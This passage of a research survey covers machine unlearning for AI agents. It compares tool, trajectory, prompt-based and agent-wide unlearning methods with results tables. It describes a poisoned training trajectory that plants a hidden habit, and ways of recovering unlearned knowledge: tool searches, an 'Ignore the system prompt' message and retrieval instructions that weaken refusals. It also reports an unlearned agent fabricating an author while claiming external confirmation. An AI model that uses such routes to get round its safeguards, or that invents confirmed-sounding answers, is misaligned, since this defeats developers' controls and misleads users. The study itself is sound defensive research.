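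The nearest unlearning experiment, *VLA-Forget* (Ranjan and Polyzou, 2026), used OpenVLA-7B, a model that takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. Ranjan and Polyzou wanted to remove unwanted behaviour, such as picking up a red cup when told to pick up a blue one. Their method edits the vision encoder, the connector and the language model in turn. It combines gradient ascent on the unwanted behaviour with terms that preserve other actions and the model's processing of other images.

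On data from real robots, the edited model completed 78% of its tasks and behaved unsafely in 5% of tests. Gradient ascent also reached 5% unsafe behaviour, but its task success was only 40%. NPO had 74% success and 8% unsafe behaviour. Unlearning methods with similar safety scores can therefore differ widely in how well the model still completes tasks. The comparison omits the unmodified model's success rate, so readers can't tell how much the best method reduced task success. Ranjan and Polyzou also leave open whether their method removed knowledge or suppressed behaviour.

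Without a direct test, nobody can say how much of its ordinary computer-use ability an agent would lose through unlearning, or whether it would forget too much and get worse at legitimate tasks such as installing a security update.

We also don't know whether unlearning would hold when the removed knowledge appears in a screenshot. Even agents that haven't undergone unlearning can respond very differently to information on a screen than to information in an instruction. *SEAM* (2026) is a benchmark that spreads the signs of harm across several screens. Adding one sentence about the hazard to the user's instruction, with the screens unchanged, reduced harmful actions by 16 to 81 percentage points in general-purpose models. Two agents built for computer use mostly ignored the sentence and still acted harmfully in 71.6% and 50.7% of cases. A test of an unlearned agent would therefore need to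 present the same hazardous task both in the instruction and on the screen, and compare the results with those of the original agent.

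## Removing the use of a tool or a sequence of actions: ToolDelete and GiRPO

Besides facts and answers, a developer might want an agent to forget how to use a particular tool or carry out a particular sequence of actions, called a trajectory. ToolDelete makes a model forget how to use a chosen tool, and GiRPO discourages an agent from repeating a chosen trajectory. Both were tested on language models that work in text, without screenshots. The researchers seem to have removed only ordinary tools and trajectories, so the experiments don't test whether dangerous skills can be separated from a model's other skills.

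### ToolDelete: forgetting a tool

A tool is an outside program that a model calls by writing a command in a fixed format. A call to a currency converter, for example, might include an amount and two currency codes. Developers often teach a model to use tools by fine-tuning it on requests paired with the right calls, which stores the skill in the weights. *Tool Unlearning for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng and Amiri, 2025) introduces ToolDelete, a method designed to remove this skill for chosen tools. A company might want to remove it because a tool has a security flaw, privacy rules require it, or the tool's maker has withdrawn the tool. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes ToolDelete as the first unlearning framework designed to remove a skill.

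The target is the skill and not the training examples that taught it. A model could forget every example of a currency conversion in its training data and still know how to convert currencies. Cheng and Amiri therefore define success by how much the model knows about a tool. Write $f_0$ for the model before it learned any tools, $f$ for the model after that training, $f'$ for the unlearned model, and $g(f, t)$ for how much model $f$ knows about using tool $t$. They want three things, on average over the tools concerned:

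- For the forgotten tools, $g(f', t) \le g(f_0, t)$. The model should know no more about them than it did before it learned any tools.
- For the other tools, $g(f', t) \approx g(f, t)$.
- For general skills such as answering questions and following instructions, the unlearned model should do about as well as $f_0$.

$g$ can't be measured directly from a model's weights, so ToolDelete uses the model's answers instead. It gives $f_0$ the requests that need a forgotten tool and records the replies. If asked to convert 100 dollars into euros, $f_0$ might give a rough figure from memory or explain how to work it out, but it wouldn't write a correct call to the converter. ToolDelete uses these replies as the new training targets for the forgotten tools and keeps the original calls as the targets for the others.

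ToolDelete trains the model to reply without using a tool when a request calls for a forgotten one, whereas gradient ascent gives the model no specific response to learn. One version uses ordinary fine-tuning on these tool-free replies. Another uses direct preference optimization, the method from which NPO derives, with the tool-free reply as preferred and the old tool call as rejected. To protect general skills, ToolDelete also adds a vector of weight differences to the model, using the same kind of weight arithmetic as SKU.

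In Cheng and Amiri's main comparison, the score on requests for the forgotten tools fell from 75.7 to 28.7. A model that they retrained without those tools scored 38.5. It could still handle some of the requests, presumably because it had learned to use similar tools.

If the ideal is a model that behaves as though it had never trained on the tools, ToolDelete's score is ten points too low. The gap might even help an outsider work out which tools the developer had removed. Under the first condition, the lower score still counts as more thorough forgetting, because that condition sets a maximum for what the model may still know but no minimum.

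Cheng and Amiri also built a membership inference attack, which uses a model's behaviour to infer whether something was in its training data. Such attacks usually test for individual examples, but theirs, LiRA-Tool, tests for knowledge of a whole tool, which better suits ToolDelete's aim. LiRA-Tool does not measure whether someone could restore the skill, and Cheng and Amiri did not test ToolDelete against an adversary. All the models had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

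For a computer-use agent, the closest thing to such a tool is probably a command-line program, such as a password cracker. Many of these programs print their own instructions on request, so an agent that had forgotten the right command could look it up, much as the agents in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026) used tools to recover facts that their base models had unlearned. The agent could also use a different program that does the same job.

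### Why forget a whole trajectory?

*Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents* (Shi and Wang, 2026) starts from a different problem, in which someone has tampered with one of the trajectories used to train an agent. In an invented scenario, a household agent puts an alarm clock on a desk as instructed, but between two legitimate steps it also runs the microwave, which smuggles out a hidden object. The task succeeds, so training rewards the whole sequence. Later, the agent may run the microwave again when it reaches a similar point in another task, such as standing at a desk with an egg in its hand.

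Making the agent forget how to run a microwave would stop this, but it would also stop the agent from heating food. Shi and Wang conclude that the smallest sensible unit to unlearn is the trajectory. AgentHazard's harmful sequences, which are made up of legitimate steps, pose a similar problem.

Their two goals are for the agent to stop reproducing the forget trajectory and to still complete the task that the trajectory completed, as well as all its other tasks. The second goal makes sense for a poisoned household chore, but it means the method can't be used to stop an agent from doing a harmful task. An agent that meets both goals will still delete the records of a break-in, for example, by a different route.

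### How GiRPO works

GiRPO stands for Group-injected Relative Policy Optimization. It builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of the trial-and-error training that developers use on agents. In GRPO, the agent makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt receives a reward. The method then computes an advantage for each attempt, which says how much better or worse it was than the rest of its group:

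$$\hat{A}_l = \frac{r_l - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_l$ is the reward for attempt $l$, $\mu$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes an attempt's actions more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

GRPO has no way to push the agent away from one particular trajectory. GiRPO adds one in four steps.

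1. The agent makes a group of real attempts at a task. If the task has a forget trajectory, GiRPO adds that trajectory to the group as though the agent had just produced it. Any real attempt that is identical to it is thrown out.
2. GiRPO gives the forget trajectory a reward slightly below the worst real attempt, $r_f = \min_l r_l - \delta$, where $\delta$ is a small positive number.
3. It computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the real attempts only, so their advantages are the same as in ordinary GRPO.
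4. It scores the forget trajectory against those same figures, but caps the penalty at $\lambda$:

$$\hat{A}_f = \max\left(\frac{r_f - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon},\ -\lambda\right)$$

Shi and Wang use an example to explain why the third and fourth steps are there. Four real attempts succeed and earn 10 points each, and $\delta$ is 0.1, so the forget trajectory gets 9.9. If the statistics included all five rewards, the average would be 9.98 and the standard deviation 0.04. Each real attempt would then have an advantage of $0.02/0.04 = +0.5$, and the forget trajectory would have an advantage of $-0.08/0.04 = -2$.

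| Method | Advantage of each real attempt | Advantage of the forget trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without the forget trajectory | 0 | – |
| GRPO with it in the statistics | +0.5 | −2.0 |
| GiRPO, with the cap at 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

The +0.5 is an artefact. The four attempts were equally good, so there is nothing to learn from comparing them, but training would still reinforce all of them. A smaller $\delta$ wouldn't help, because $\delta$ cancels out when all the real attempts earn the same reward, and the advantages are always +0.5 and −2.

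With GiRPO, the average is 10 and the standard deviation is zero, so the real attempts correctly get an advantage of zero. But the forget trajectory's advantage would be a huge negative number, because −0.1 is divided by almost zero. The cap limits it to −0.1. A standard deviation near zero is common, since an agent that has mastered a task succeeds nearly every time.

The cap can also make training push harder against ordinary failures than against the trajectory it is supposed to remove. Suppose that two of the four attempts earn 10 and two earn 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 5, so each failed attempt has an advantage of −1. The forget trajectory, with a reward of −0.1, would have an advantage of −1.02, but the same cap of 0.1 cuts that to −0.1. Training would then push ten times harder against each failed attempt. A cap of 1 would make the two about equal, and Shi and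 Wang also examined caps of 1, 2 and 5.

The advantages feed into GRPO's usual objective. For each action, let $\rho$ be its current probability divided by its probability when the round of attempts began. The action contributes

$$\min\big(\rho\hat{A},\ \text{clip}(\rho,\ 1-\varepsilon,\ 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

where the clip function keeps $\rho$ between the two limits. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, for example, once an action in the forget trajectory has lost a fifth of its probability, this formula stops pushing it down until the next round. A KL term, applied only to tasks without a forget trajectory, keeps the agent close to its original behaviour there.

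GiRPO's handling of trajectories differs less from that of older methods than Shi and Wang suggest. They stress that GiRPO treats the trajectory as a whole, while older methods split it into separate prompts and responses. But GiRPO still sums over single actions, giving every action in the forget trajectory the same penalty, including the harmless ones, and the older methods also showed the model the full history before each action. A more important difference may be that GiRPO lets the agent practise other ways of doing the same task and rewards it when they work.

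### A simulated house and a simulated shop

The experiments used two established tests of agents. One is *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), a simulated house that an agent can explore through text. A typical task is to put a clean apple on a side table. The agent reads a description of the room, chooses actions such as going to the fridge or opening a drawer, and reads what happens. In "Clean" tasks, one of six types, the agent has to find an object, wash it in a sink and put it somewhere.

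Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built an imitation shopping site with 1.18 million real products. The agent receives a request, such as one for a waterproof shoe in a certain colour under 90 dollars, and can type a search or choose a button by name. Its score for a purchase is

$$r = r_{\text{type}} \cdot \frac{\text{attributes matched} + \text{options matched} + \text{price}}{\text{attributes requested} + \text{options requested} + 1}$$

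where "price" is 1 if the product is within budget and 0 otherwise, and $r_{\text{type}}$ is low if the agent has bought the wrong kind of thing. A shopper who asked for two attributes and one option, and got a product within budget that lacked one attribute, would give the agent $3/4$. The success rate counts only perfect scores.

ALFWorld and WebShop are both much simpler than operating a real desktop. The ALFWorld agent picks from a printed list of permitted actions, and the WebShop agent never has to find a button on a screen. Shi and Wang used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for ALFWorld and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for WebShop, two small open-weight models from 2024 that had been further trained on these tests. Their 3,553 ALFWorld tasks match the training set provided by Shridhar and colleagues, both in total and in the number of each type. The 274 tasks that Shridhar and colleagues held out for evaluation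 don't appear to have been used, so the success rates don't show how well the agent would perform in an unfamiliar house after unlearning.

### How much the agents forgot and how well they still worked

Shi and Wang measured forgetting in two ways. Exact match is the share of attempts whose action sequence is identical to the forget trajectory. For judged similarity, GPT-4o-mini rates how closely the strategy in an attempt resembles the one in the forget trajectory. An unmodified agent's runs also differ from one another, so the original agent's scores are well below 100% and serve as the baseline.

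In the first test, the forget set contained one trajectory for each of the 650 Clean tasks, and the other five task types were the ones to preserve.

| Method | Success, Clean tasks | Exact match | Judged similarity | Success, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 91.5% | 33.9% | 83.0% | 87.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.9% | 0.2% | 13.4% | 76.6% |
| NPO | 1.2% | 0.5% | 13.6% | 85.6% |
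| Direct preference optimization | 83.9% | 19.9% | 75.1% | 82.0% |
| GRPO on the other tasks only | 92.2% | 23.4% | 83.0% | 90.6% |
| NPO with GRPO on the other tasks | 82.5% | 12.2% | 67.4% | 89.0% |
| GiRPO | 88.4% | 1.4% | 60.5% | 88.5% |

Gradient ascent and NPO stopped the agent from repeating the trajectories by making it unable to do Clean tasks. GiRPO reduced exact repetition by nearly as much, and its success rate fell by about three points. It has by far the best trade-off on Shi and Wang's chosen measures.

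They repeated the experiment with the task types "Heat" and "Cool", with 100 tasks drawn at random from all six types, and with 100 of 1,000 WebShop tasks. The table shows the figures for the tasks with forget trajectories, before and after GiRPO.

| Tasks | Success | Exact match | Judged similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 91.1% → 87.6% | 26.6% → 3.7% | 79.2% → 60.3% |
| Cool | 83.7% → 86.5% | 19.7% → 3.6% | 76.4% → 61.7% |
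| Random mixture | 82.0% → 87.0% | 19.0% → 6.7% | 75.4% → 70.4% |
| WebShop | 68.1% → 76.2% | 19.4% → 3.9% | 86.5% → 79.5% |

On WebShop, gradient ascent lowered exact repetition to 6.2% but also lowered success to 54.5%. NPO did poorly on both measures, with 16.9% exact repetition and 58.7% success. Only GiRPO raised success on the tasks with forget trajectories.

The agent's improvement at shopping is more likely due to practice than to forgetting, because GiRPO trains on real, rewarded attempts at the target tasks. The plain GRPO comparison was trained only on the other tasks, where its success rate rose to 67.3%, slightly above GiRPO's 66.6%. Separating the two effects would require a GRPO run on all the tasks without forget trajectories, which Shi and Wang don't report.

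The comparison with NPO has a similar flaw, which Shi and Wang partly correct in their appendix. In the main test, NPO's retain set contained no Clean tasks, so its training did nothing to preserve the agent's ability to do them. When they added alternative trajectories for the Clean tasks as NPO's retain data, success on those tasks rose from 1.2% to 87.85%, almost matching GiRPO. Exact repetition was 12.0%, clearly worse than GiRPO's 1.4%, and success on Cool tasks fell by 20 points, perhaps because this version had no retain data for them. They don't report a version of NPO with both kinds of retain data. GiRPO may well beat it, but the collapse in the main results mostly reflects the data the older methods were given.

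### What exact match leaves out

A single extra step turns an exact match into a complete miss. Shi and Wang print two runs of the alarm-clock task that show how little may have to change. (They label the two runs inconsistently, but the shorter one matches their sample of forget data.) In the forget trajectory, the agent goes to the dresser, takes the clock, goes to the desk and puts the clock down. In the run after unlearning, it first goes to a drawer, opens it and finds nothing, then takes the same four steps.

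The agent has forgotten the trajectory according to exact match, even though the second run repeats the whole of the first, in the same order, after two wasted steps. If the last four actions had been the harmful part, the harm would still have happened.

One example can't show how common this is, but the judged similarities are consistent with it. On Clean tasks, similarity fell from 83.0% to 60.5%, a real drop but far smaller than the drop in exact repetition. On WebShop it fell only from 86.5% to 79.5%. In the random mixture, which is closest to the case of a developer wanting to remove a few scattered trajectories, it fell by 5.0 points under GiRPO and by 4.0 points under plain GRPO, which used no forget trajectories. Most of that small drop therefore came with any further training. Exact repetition in the mixture fell by 12.3 points under GiRPO and by 7.0 points under plain GRPO.

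The high similarity is partly due to the tasks. Any agent that washes an apple and puts it on a table has to find the apple, take it to a sink and carry it to the table. Gradient ascent reduced similarity to 13.4% on Clean tasks only because the agent had stopped succeeding. Completing a task therefore conflicts with avoiding the forgotten behaviour if "the same behaviour" means more than an identical list of actions. The original agent usually succeeded without repeating the exact forget trajectory. It completed 91.5% of Clean tasks and repeated the trajectory in 33.9% of attempts, so it succeeded by some other sequence in at least 57% of attempts.

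That makes one of Shi and Wang's explanations hard to accept. They split the 650 forget trajectories into 595 that had completed the task and 55 that had failed. After unlearning, the agent succeeded on 92.94% of the first group and 40% of the second, which they describe as changes from 100% and 0%. They suggest that unlearning a success removes the only successful path the agent knew, while unlearning a failure steers it towards better ones. But they had sorted the tasks by the outcome of one run. Because the agent's behaviour is partly random, the unchanged agent would probably have failed at some of the 595 and succeeded at some of the 55 if it had tried again. Without that second attempt for comparison, nobody can tell how much of either change is due to unlearning.

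### None of the forgotten trajectories appears to have been harmful

Shi and Wang use the poisoned alarm-clock run in their introduction to motivate trajectory unlearning, but not in their experiments. They don't describe inserting a harmful action into any trajectory. The examples in their appendix show an agent moving an alarm clock from a dresser to a desk and an agent buying a brown T-shirt.

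The forget trajectories appear to be one ordinary run per task by the agent itself. Of the 650 for Clean tasks, 595 (91.5%) succeeded, which matches the original agent's success rate. The experiment therefore tested whether an agent can be discouraged from repeating its own normal behaviour, and in the Clean setting it did so for every task of that type.

There are reasons to doubt that GiRPO would remove a poisoned routine. Suppose the agent has learned to run the microwave on the way to the desk. GiRPO penalises the one recorded trajectory that includes this step. If the agent also checks an empty drawer before running the microwave, the attempt differs from the recorded one, so it stays in the group of real attempts and earns the full reward for completing the task. The method does not single out the microwave as the problem, and if all the other attempts succeed too, this one gets an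 advantage of zero and the habit remains. The general penalty on each action in the recorded trajectory might weaken the habit somewhat, but it would also weaken the legitimate steps.

A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could put the microwave step into some of the training trajectories, train an agent until it picked up the habit, apply GiRPO to the poisoned runs, and count how often the agent still ran the microwave without a reason. They would have to check other tasks too, because Shi and Wang warn that the habit can spread to tasks where nobody expects it. Exact match can't detect that because it compares each run only with the forget trajectory for the same task.

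### Forgetting by instruction

In *Secure Forgetting*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had already proposed a way to make agents forget trajectories without changing the model's weights. They focus on agents whose owners rent access to a language model and can't change it. Such an agent stores what it learns on the job in a separate memory file, which records the situations it met, what it did and how well that worked. Their concern is privacy, because a household robot that always goes from the living room to the medicine cabinet when its owner mentions pills could reveal the owner's illness to anyone who gained access to it.

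Their framework covers three kinds of forgetting. An agent can forget a state, such as a particular cabinet, and never go there again. It can forget a trajectory, and may still visit each place but not in the old order. Or it can forget an environment and behave as though it had never been there. In every case, the owner deletes the relevant entries from the memory file and then gives the agent an instruction that keeps it from repeating the behaviour.

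A second, smaller language model writes that instruction. Ye and colleagues call it the conversion model and train it by trial and error:

1. It receives a request, such as to stop the agent from using a certain route, and writes several candidate instructions.
2. The agent tries to work under each of them.
3. Instructions that produced the desired forgetting count as preferred, and the others as rejected.
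4. Direct preference optimization on these pairs teaches the conversion model to write more instructions like the preferred ones.

For a task of putting a mug in a cabinet, one resulting instruction was to search the farthest places, such as the garbage can or the fridge, before the cabinets. The agent takes a different route because it is following an instruction to search inefficiently.

Ye and colleagues report that all the targeted trajectories on ALFWorld were unlearned within five tries. On the first try, the rate was 100% with GPT-4o-mini, 97% with Llama-3.3-70B and 85% with Claude 3 Haiku, and the agents' success rates fell by only three points each. The instructions were less precise when the target was a category of tasks. GPT-4o-mini, told to forget tasks that involve heating, also declined to put an object in a microwave without heating it. Claude 3 Haiku made the opposite mistake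 and attempted to put a hot mug in a cabinet, apparently without inferring that this required heating the mug. When Ye and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to forget two categories at once, its success rate dropped from 85% to 70%.

They also tested whether an outsider could work out what an agent had forgotten by setting it tasks and watching what it did. In a simple grid world, the agent with GPT-4o-mini followed the target route 95% of the time before unlearning and never afterwards, just like an agent that had never seen the route. But the outsider in this test couldn't read the agent's instructions. One of the printed examples of these instructions names the exact cabinet to avoid, so anyone who read them would learn what the agent was supposed to forget.

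The method can delete a record from a memory file, but most hazardous knowledge is in the weights, where the method can only instruct the agent not to use it. By design, this suppresses the knowledge instead of removing it, and it has the same weakness as a refusal.

### GiRPO's test of the prompt-based method

Shi and Wang tested the approach on their own ALFWorld tasks, working from the paper's description because Ye and colleagues had not published their code. Their version puts the forget trajectory in the agent's system prompt and tells the agent to avoid it. With one trajectory per prompt, exact repetition on Clean tasks fell only from 33.9% to 29.4%. It rose to 31.2% when "Ignore the system prompt" was added to the user's message. On two of the six task types, repetition was slightly higher with the instruction than without it.

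They then put 50 forget trajectories into each prompt. They describe the unlearning as much worse in this setting, but by their own figures the agent forgot more, with exact repetition over all six task types falling from 22.8% to 9.2%. The agent did become less competent, with success falling from 88.1% to 76.6%.

This is a weak test of the original method. Shi and Wang's instructions seem to come from a fixed template rather than the trained conversion model, and Ye and colleagues had found that their method worked noticeably worse without that model. In ALFWorld's state-forgetting test, for example, removing it lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate from 100% to 84%. Ye and colleagues also used large general-purpose models that follow instructions well, whereas Shi and Wang used a 3-billion-parameter model trained intensively on the same chores it was tested on, so a new paragraph in its prompt may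 have had little effect. The two papers also count different things as forgetting, so their percentages can't be compared directly.

The test supports Shi and Wang's general point that a user may be able to persuade an agent to ignore an instruction. They also call trajectory unlearning "fundamentally more durable" than guardrails, arguing that it removes the behaviour from the model itself. They haven't shown this, because they attacked the prompt-based method but not GiRPO. They leave to future work the question of whether fine-tuning or a clever prompt would bring back a forgotten trajectory.

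## Recovery through tools and memory: ATU and AUBench

A computer-use agent can often recover a forgotten fact by looking it up, without fine-tuning or a clever prompt. Most of these agents can open a browser, and many keep notes from earlier tasks. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) described an early form of this problem, in which a user puts the missing knowledge into the prompt. In their example, a model has perfectly unlearned what a tiger is but still knows about cats, stripes and size. If a user tells it that a tiger is a big striped cat, it can then reason about tigers. Even a model that never trained on a forbidden subject has this weakness, so the researchers argue that developers still need to filter a model's inputs and outputs.

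An agent can fetch the missing text by itself, and researchers began measuring the consequences in 2026. The agents they studied use text rather than screenshots. The forget sets cover public figures, Harry Potter books, fictional authors and medical exam questions, but not weapons or hacking.

### What tools gave back

*Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, published in August 2026, introduces the term "tool-mediated recovery" for an agent's use of tools to find what its base model has unlearned. The researchers applied NPO to Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and tested it on two benchmarks, MUSE Books (questions about the Harry Potter books) and RWKU (questions about famous people). The scores measure how much of the correct answer appears in the model's reply, so lower is better for the forget set.

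| Model | MUSE Books | RWKU |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no tools | 37.9 | 57.7 |
| Original, with tools | 43.3 | 74.6 |
| After NPO, no tools | 9.7 | 44.6 |
| After NPO, with tools | 29.8 | 68.6 |

NPO cut recall of the books from 37.9 to 9.7, but recall rose back to 29.8 once the model had tools. On RWKU, the unlearned agent scored higher than the original model did without tools.

Not all of this is recovery, because tools also helped the original model. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 17.7 on the books before unlearning, 10.0 after NPO, and 32.9 after NPO with tools. The last score is almost twice the first, so the tools must have supplied facts that the original model couldn't recall either. With tools, the original Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.9, only two points more than the unlearned version, so NPO had made almost no difference to what the agent could tell a user.

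In at least one case, unlearning had apparently only suppressed a fact, because the agent's answer seems to have come from the model's weights and not from the search. A question described King as a writer of horror and suspense and asked where he was born. Without tools, the unlearned model replied that Robert Louis Stevenson was born in Edinburgh. As an agent, it ran a search, reported that the search had found no birthplace, and then correctly named Portland, Maine, "based on general knowledge".

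The agent's prompts alone don't explain the higher scores. With the prompts but no tools, the NPO model scored 45.8 on RWKU, close to its 44.6 as a plain chatbot. But this control doesn't rule out that search results on a related subject help a model produce something it still knows.

### ATU's two stages

The same researchers proposed a remedy called Agentic Tool Unlearning (ATU). They assume that a developer releases a model's weights and someone else decides which tools to attach. The developer can't block a website or filter the search results, so any restriction has to be part of the model.

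The first stage is ordinary unlearning, for which the researchers tried gradient ascent, direct preference optimization, refusal training and NPO. In the second stage, they put the unlearned model into a simulated agent with tools such as web search, Wikipedia and a database of relevant texts. They then trained the model with GRPO, the trial-and-error method that GiRPO also builds on. The agent makes four attempts at each question, and a separate language model reads each full trajectory and assigns a reward. For questions about the forget target, the rewards are as follows:

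| Reward | What happened in the attempt |
|---|---|
| +1.0 | The agent refused or gave an uninformative reply |
| +0.3 | The reply was ambiguous and didn't clearly reveal the answer |
| −0.5 | The agent searched for the target, but the answer did not appear |
| −1.0 | Information about the target appeared in the trajectory |
| −2.0 | The final reply revealed or paraphrased the answer |

For other questions, a correct and helpful answer earns +1, while a needless refusal or a serious fabrication earns −1. Some of these questions cover facts closely related to the target, so that the agent doesn't learn to refuse the whole subject. The set also includes 80 tasks with unrelated tools, such as a calendar and a small database, so that the agent doesn't learn to avoid tools altogether.

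Suppose four attempts at a forget question earn +1, −0.5, −1 and −2. The average is −0.625 and the standard deviation is about 1.08, so GRPO gives the attempts advantages of about +1.5, +0.1, −0.3 and −1.3. Training makes the refusal (+1) much more likely and the revealing answer (−2) much less likely. The fruitless search (−0.5) becomes slightly more likely despite its negative reward, because it did better than the group's average. If all four attempts revealed the answer, every advantage would be zero and the agent would learn nothing. For RWKU, the researchers therefore tried to include at least two safe replies in each group, using stock phrases such as "I do not know."

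### How well ATU worked

The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on RWKU, with tools available throughout. "Neighbouring knowledge" means related facts that the model should keep, so higher is better.

| First-stage method | Forget score, before → after second stage | Neighbouring knowledge, before → after second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 61.1 → 51.6 | 64.4 → 65.4 |
| Direct preference optimization | 67.1 → 53.9 | 66.4 → 67.6 |
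| Refusal training | 67.5 → 52.2 | 67.8 → 61.7 |
| NPO | 68.6 → 47.5 | 60.6 → 55.8 |

NPO followed by the second stage gave the lowest forget score, but it also lowered the score for neighbouring knowledge by almost five points. On the books, the same combination reduced the forget score from 29.8 to 15.8 and the score for material to keep only from 56.7 to 55.1. The larger Qwen3-8B did better on RWKU, where its forget score fell from 86.0 to 33.8 and its score for neighbouring knowledge rose from 80.7 to 85.7.

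After the second stage, tools raised Qwen3-4B's score on the forget questions only slightly, from 45.1 to 47.5. Most of what it still revealed therefore came from its weights, since NPO had never lowered the score below 44.6. Stronger unlearning in the first stage would probably help more than further training against tools.

After training, the agent still called a tool on 63.6% of forget questions, down from 76.6%, so most of the improvement must come from what it did with the results. It didn't always refuse to answer. When asked who wrote *The Lurking Fear and Other Stories* (H. P. Lovecraft), it searched a film database, found no author and named Ramsey Campbell, adding that "external knowledge confirms" this. When asked to complete the phrase "King of ___" for Stephen King, it wrote "abilia".

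The rewards for forget questions don't penalize made-up answers, although the rewards for other questions do. A false answer could do more damage in an agent than in a chatbot, because the agent might put it in a document or act on it.

ATU is also fairly easy to weaken. Adding an instruction to retrieve information before answering raised the forget score from 47.5 to 59.6, above the original model's 57.7 without tools. An instruction to copy the tool's output exactly raised the score to 57.7. Someone who controls the tools could also ignore the model and read the search results. ATU is more useful when nobody is trying to get around it, for instance when a company adds web search to a writing assistant and a user asks about a protected book.

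### Does rewarding refusal count as unlearning?

ATU's second stage does not remove knowledge from the weights. When an answer comes from a web page, the weights may not contain it, and training just rewards the model for not passing it on. This fits what Xu and colleagues call "behavioral suppression".

The researchers train refusal because they have in mind a developer who must keep certain content from being disclosed but has no control over the tools that others attach. They argue that citing the source of a retrieved passage wouldn't meet this requirement, because the reply would still expose the content. Disabling tools would make the agent much less useful. The developer can therefore change only the model's own behaviour.

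This is a good reason to want the behaviour, but it doesn't make the behaviour a form of unlearning. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* treats removal and suppression as separate goals with very different consequences, and leaves open which one suits a given legal or policy setting. A copyright or privacy duty might require only that the model not reproduce something, in which case suppression could be enough. But when an open-weight model contains hazardous knowledge, a user may be able to remove ATU's refusals by fine-tuning, though the researchers did not test this.

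Simpler refusal training lowered the RWKU forget score less than ATU did. Starting from the same NPO model, ordinary fine-tuning on refusals lowered the score to 59.9, and direct preference optimization on judged trajectories lowered it to 58.1, compared with 47.5 for ATU. Practice with the tools therefore adds something to refusal training, but the simpler methods took less training time and preserved more neighbouring knowledge.

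Other researchers think that a model should use forgotten facts when a user supplies them. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) give the example of a developer who might have to erase a person's records from the weights, even though that person may later want help with them. They tested six unlearning methods on TOFU's fictional authors by putting the correct answer in the prompt and then asking the question. All six methods made the models worse at using the supplied answer. After RMU, the models scored below 0.05 out of 1, and one reply was just the syllable "den" repeated.

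The remedy adds a KL penalty to the usual forget and retain terms. The penalty keeps the unlearned model's answers close to the original model's whenever the prompt contains the forgotten fact. With it, RMU's score rose to 0.99 on Gemma-2B-IT and 0.97 on Qwen3-8B. Averaged over three methods, the models' ability to answer without the supplied fact changed by only two or three percentage points.

Peng and colleagues thus train a model to give an answer for which ATU's judge would deduct two points. A developer could try to meet both standards by having the model treat a user's document differently from a page that the agent fetched, but whoever runs the agent can paste in a fetched page as their own document. In cybersecurity, even a reliable distinction wouldn't be enough, because an engineer might give the model a report on a flaw in the company's server and ask how to repair it, and an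 intruder could supply the same report. Keeping a subject out of pretraining doesn't avoid the problem either, since the model can still use text about it in the prompt.

### AUBench's definition of agent unlearning

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, published in October, define unlearning for the agent as a whole. They consider three channels through which an agent can obtain a fact: the model's weights, a persistent memory of earlier interactions, and tool calls. Their definition starts with the most that anyone can get out of the agent:

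$$\text{Rec}_f(A) = \sup_{c,\,\alpha}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget}}\big[S_f(\tau_A(x;\, c, \alpha))\big]$$

Here $A$ is the agent, $x$ is a question about the target, $c$ is the set-up (such as the model alone or the model with memory), and $\alpha$ is a strategy, meaning a permitted way of prompting the agent or using its tools. The agent's trajectory is $\tau_A$, and $S_f$ scores how much of the target knowledge it reveals. The $\sup$ gives the worst case over all set-ups and strategies.

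The unlearned agent $A^-$ must then meet two conditions:

$$\text{Rec}_f(A^-) \le \epsilon_f \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{Util}_r(A) - \text{Util}_r(A^-) \le \epsilon_r$$

The first threshold, $\epsilon_f$, limits how much of the target anyone can recover. The second, $\epsilon_r$, limits how much the agent's performance on everything else, measured by $\text{Util}_r$, may fall. Without the second threshold, an agent that never answered anything would count as a success.

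An agent meets the first condition only if its worst case stays within the threshold. If a developer sets $\epsilon_f$ at 20, an agent that scores 17 from its weights and 37 with memory fails, however little it reveals in the other set-ups. Nobody can try every strategy, so a test can show that an agent fails this condition but can't fully establish that it passes. Lin and colleagues don't set values for the thresholds, so their results can be used to compare methods but not to judge whether any of them succeeds.

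### What happened when the agents had memory and search

Lin and colleagues built their benchmark, AUBench, on TOFU. The forget set has 200 questions about 10 fictional authors, and the retain set has 3,800 questions about the other 190. They applied gradient difference, KL minimization and NPO to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. In the memory condition, a program called Mem0 adds stored records to the prompt. In the search condition, the model can search a fixed offline collection of author profiles.

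The score is token-level F1, which is twice the number of words that the reply and the correct answer share, divided by their combined length. Each pair in the table gives the forget-set score, then the retain-set score, both in per cent.

| Model and method | Weights alone | With memory | With search | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 43.6 / 43.4 | – | – | – |
| Gradient difference | 20.9 / 32.0 | 22.0 / 52.6 | 4.1 / 5.3 | 14.5 / 45.3 |
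| KL minimization | 16.8 / 19.1 | 30.1 / 48.8 | 14.9 / 18.7 | 36.9 / 63.0 |
| NPO | 21.9 / 24.7 | 27.5 / 51.6 | 10.7 / 15.1 | 18.3 / 52.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 49.8 / 50.2 | – | – | – |
| Gradient difference | 43.5 / 48.7 | 44.7 / 69.7 | 16.4 / 24.8 | 18.8 / 26.1 |
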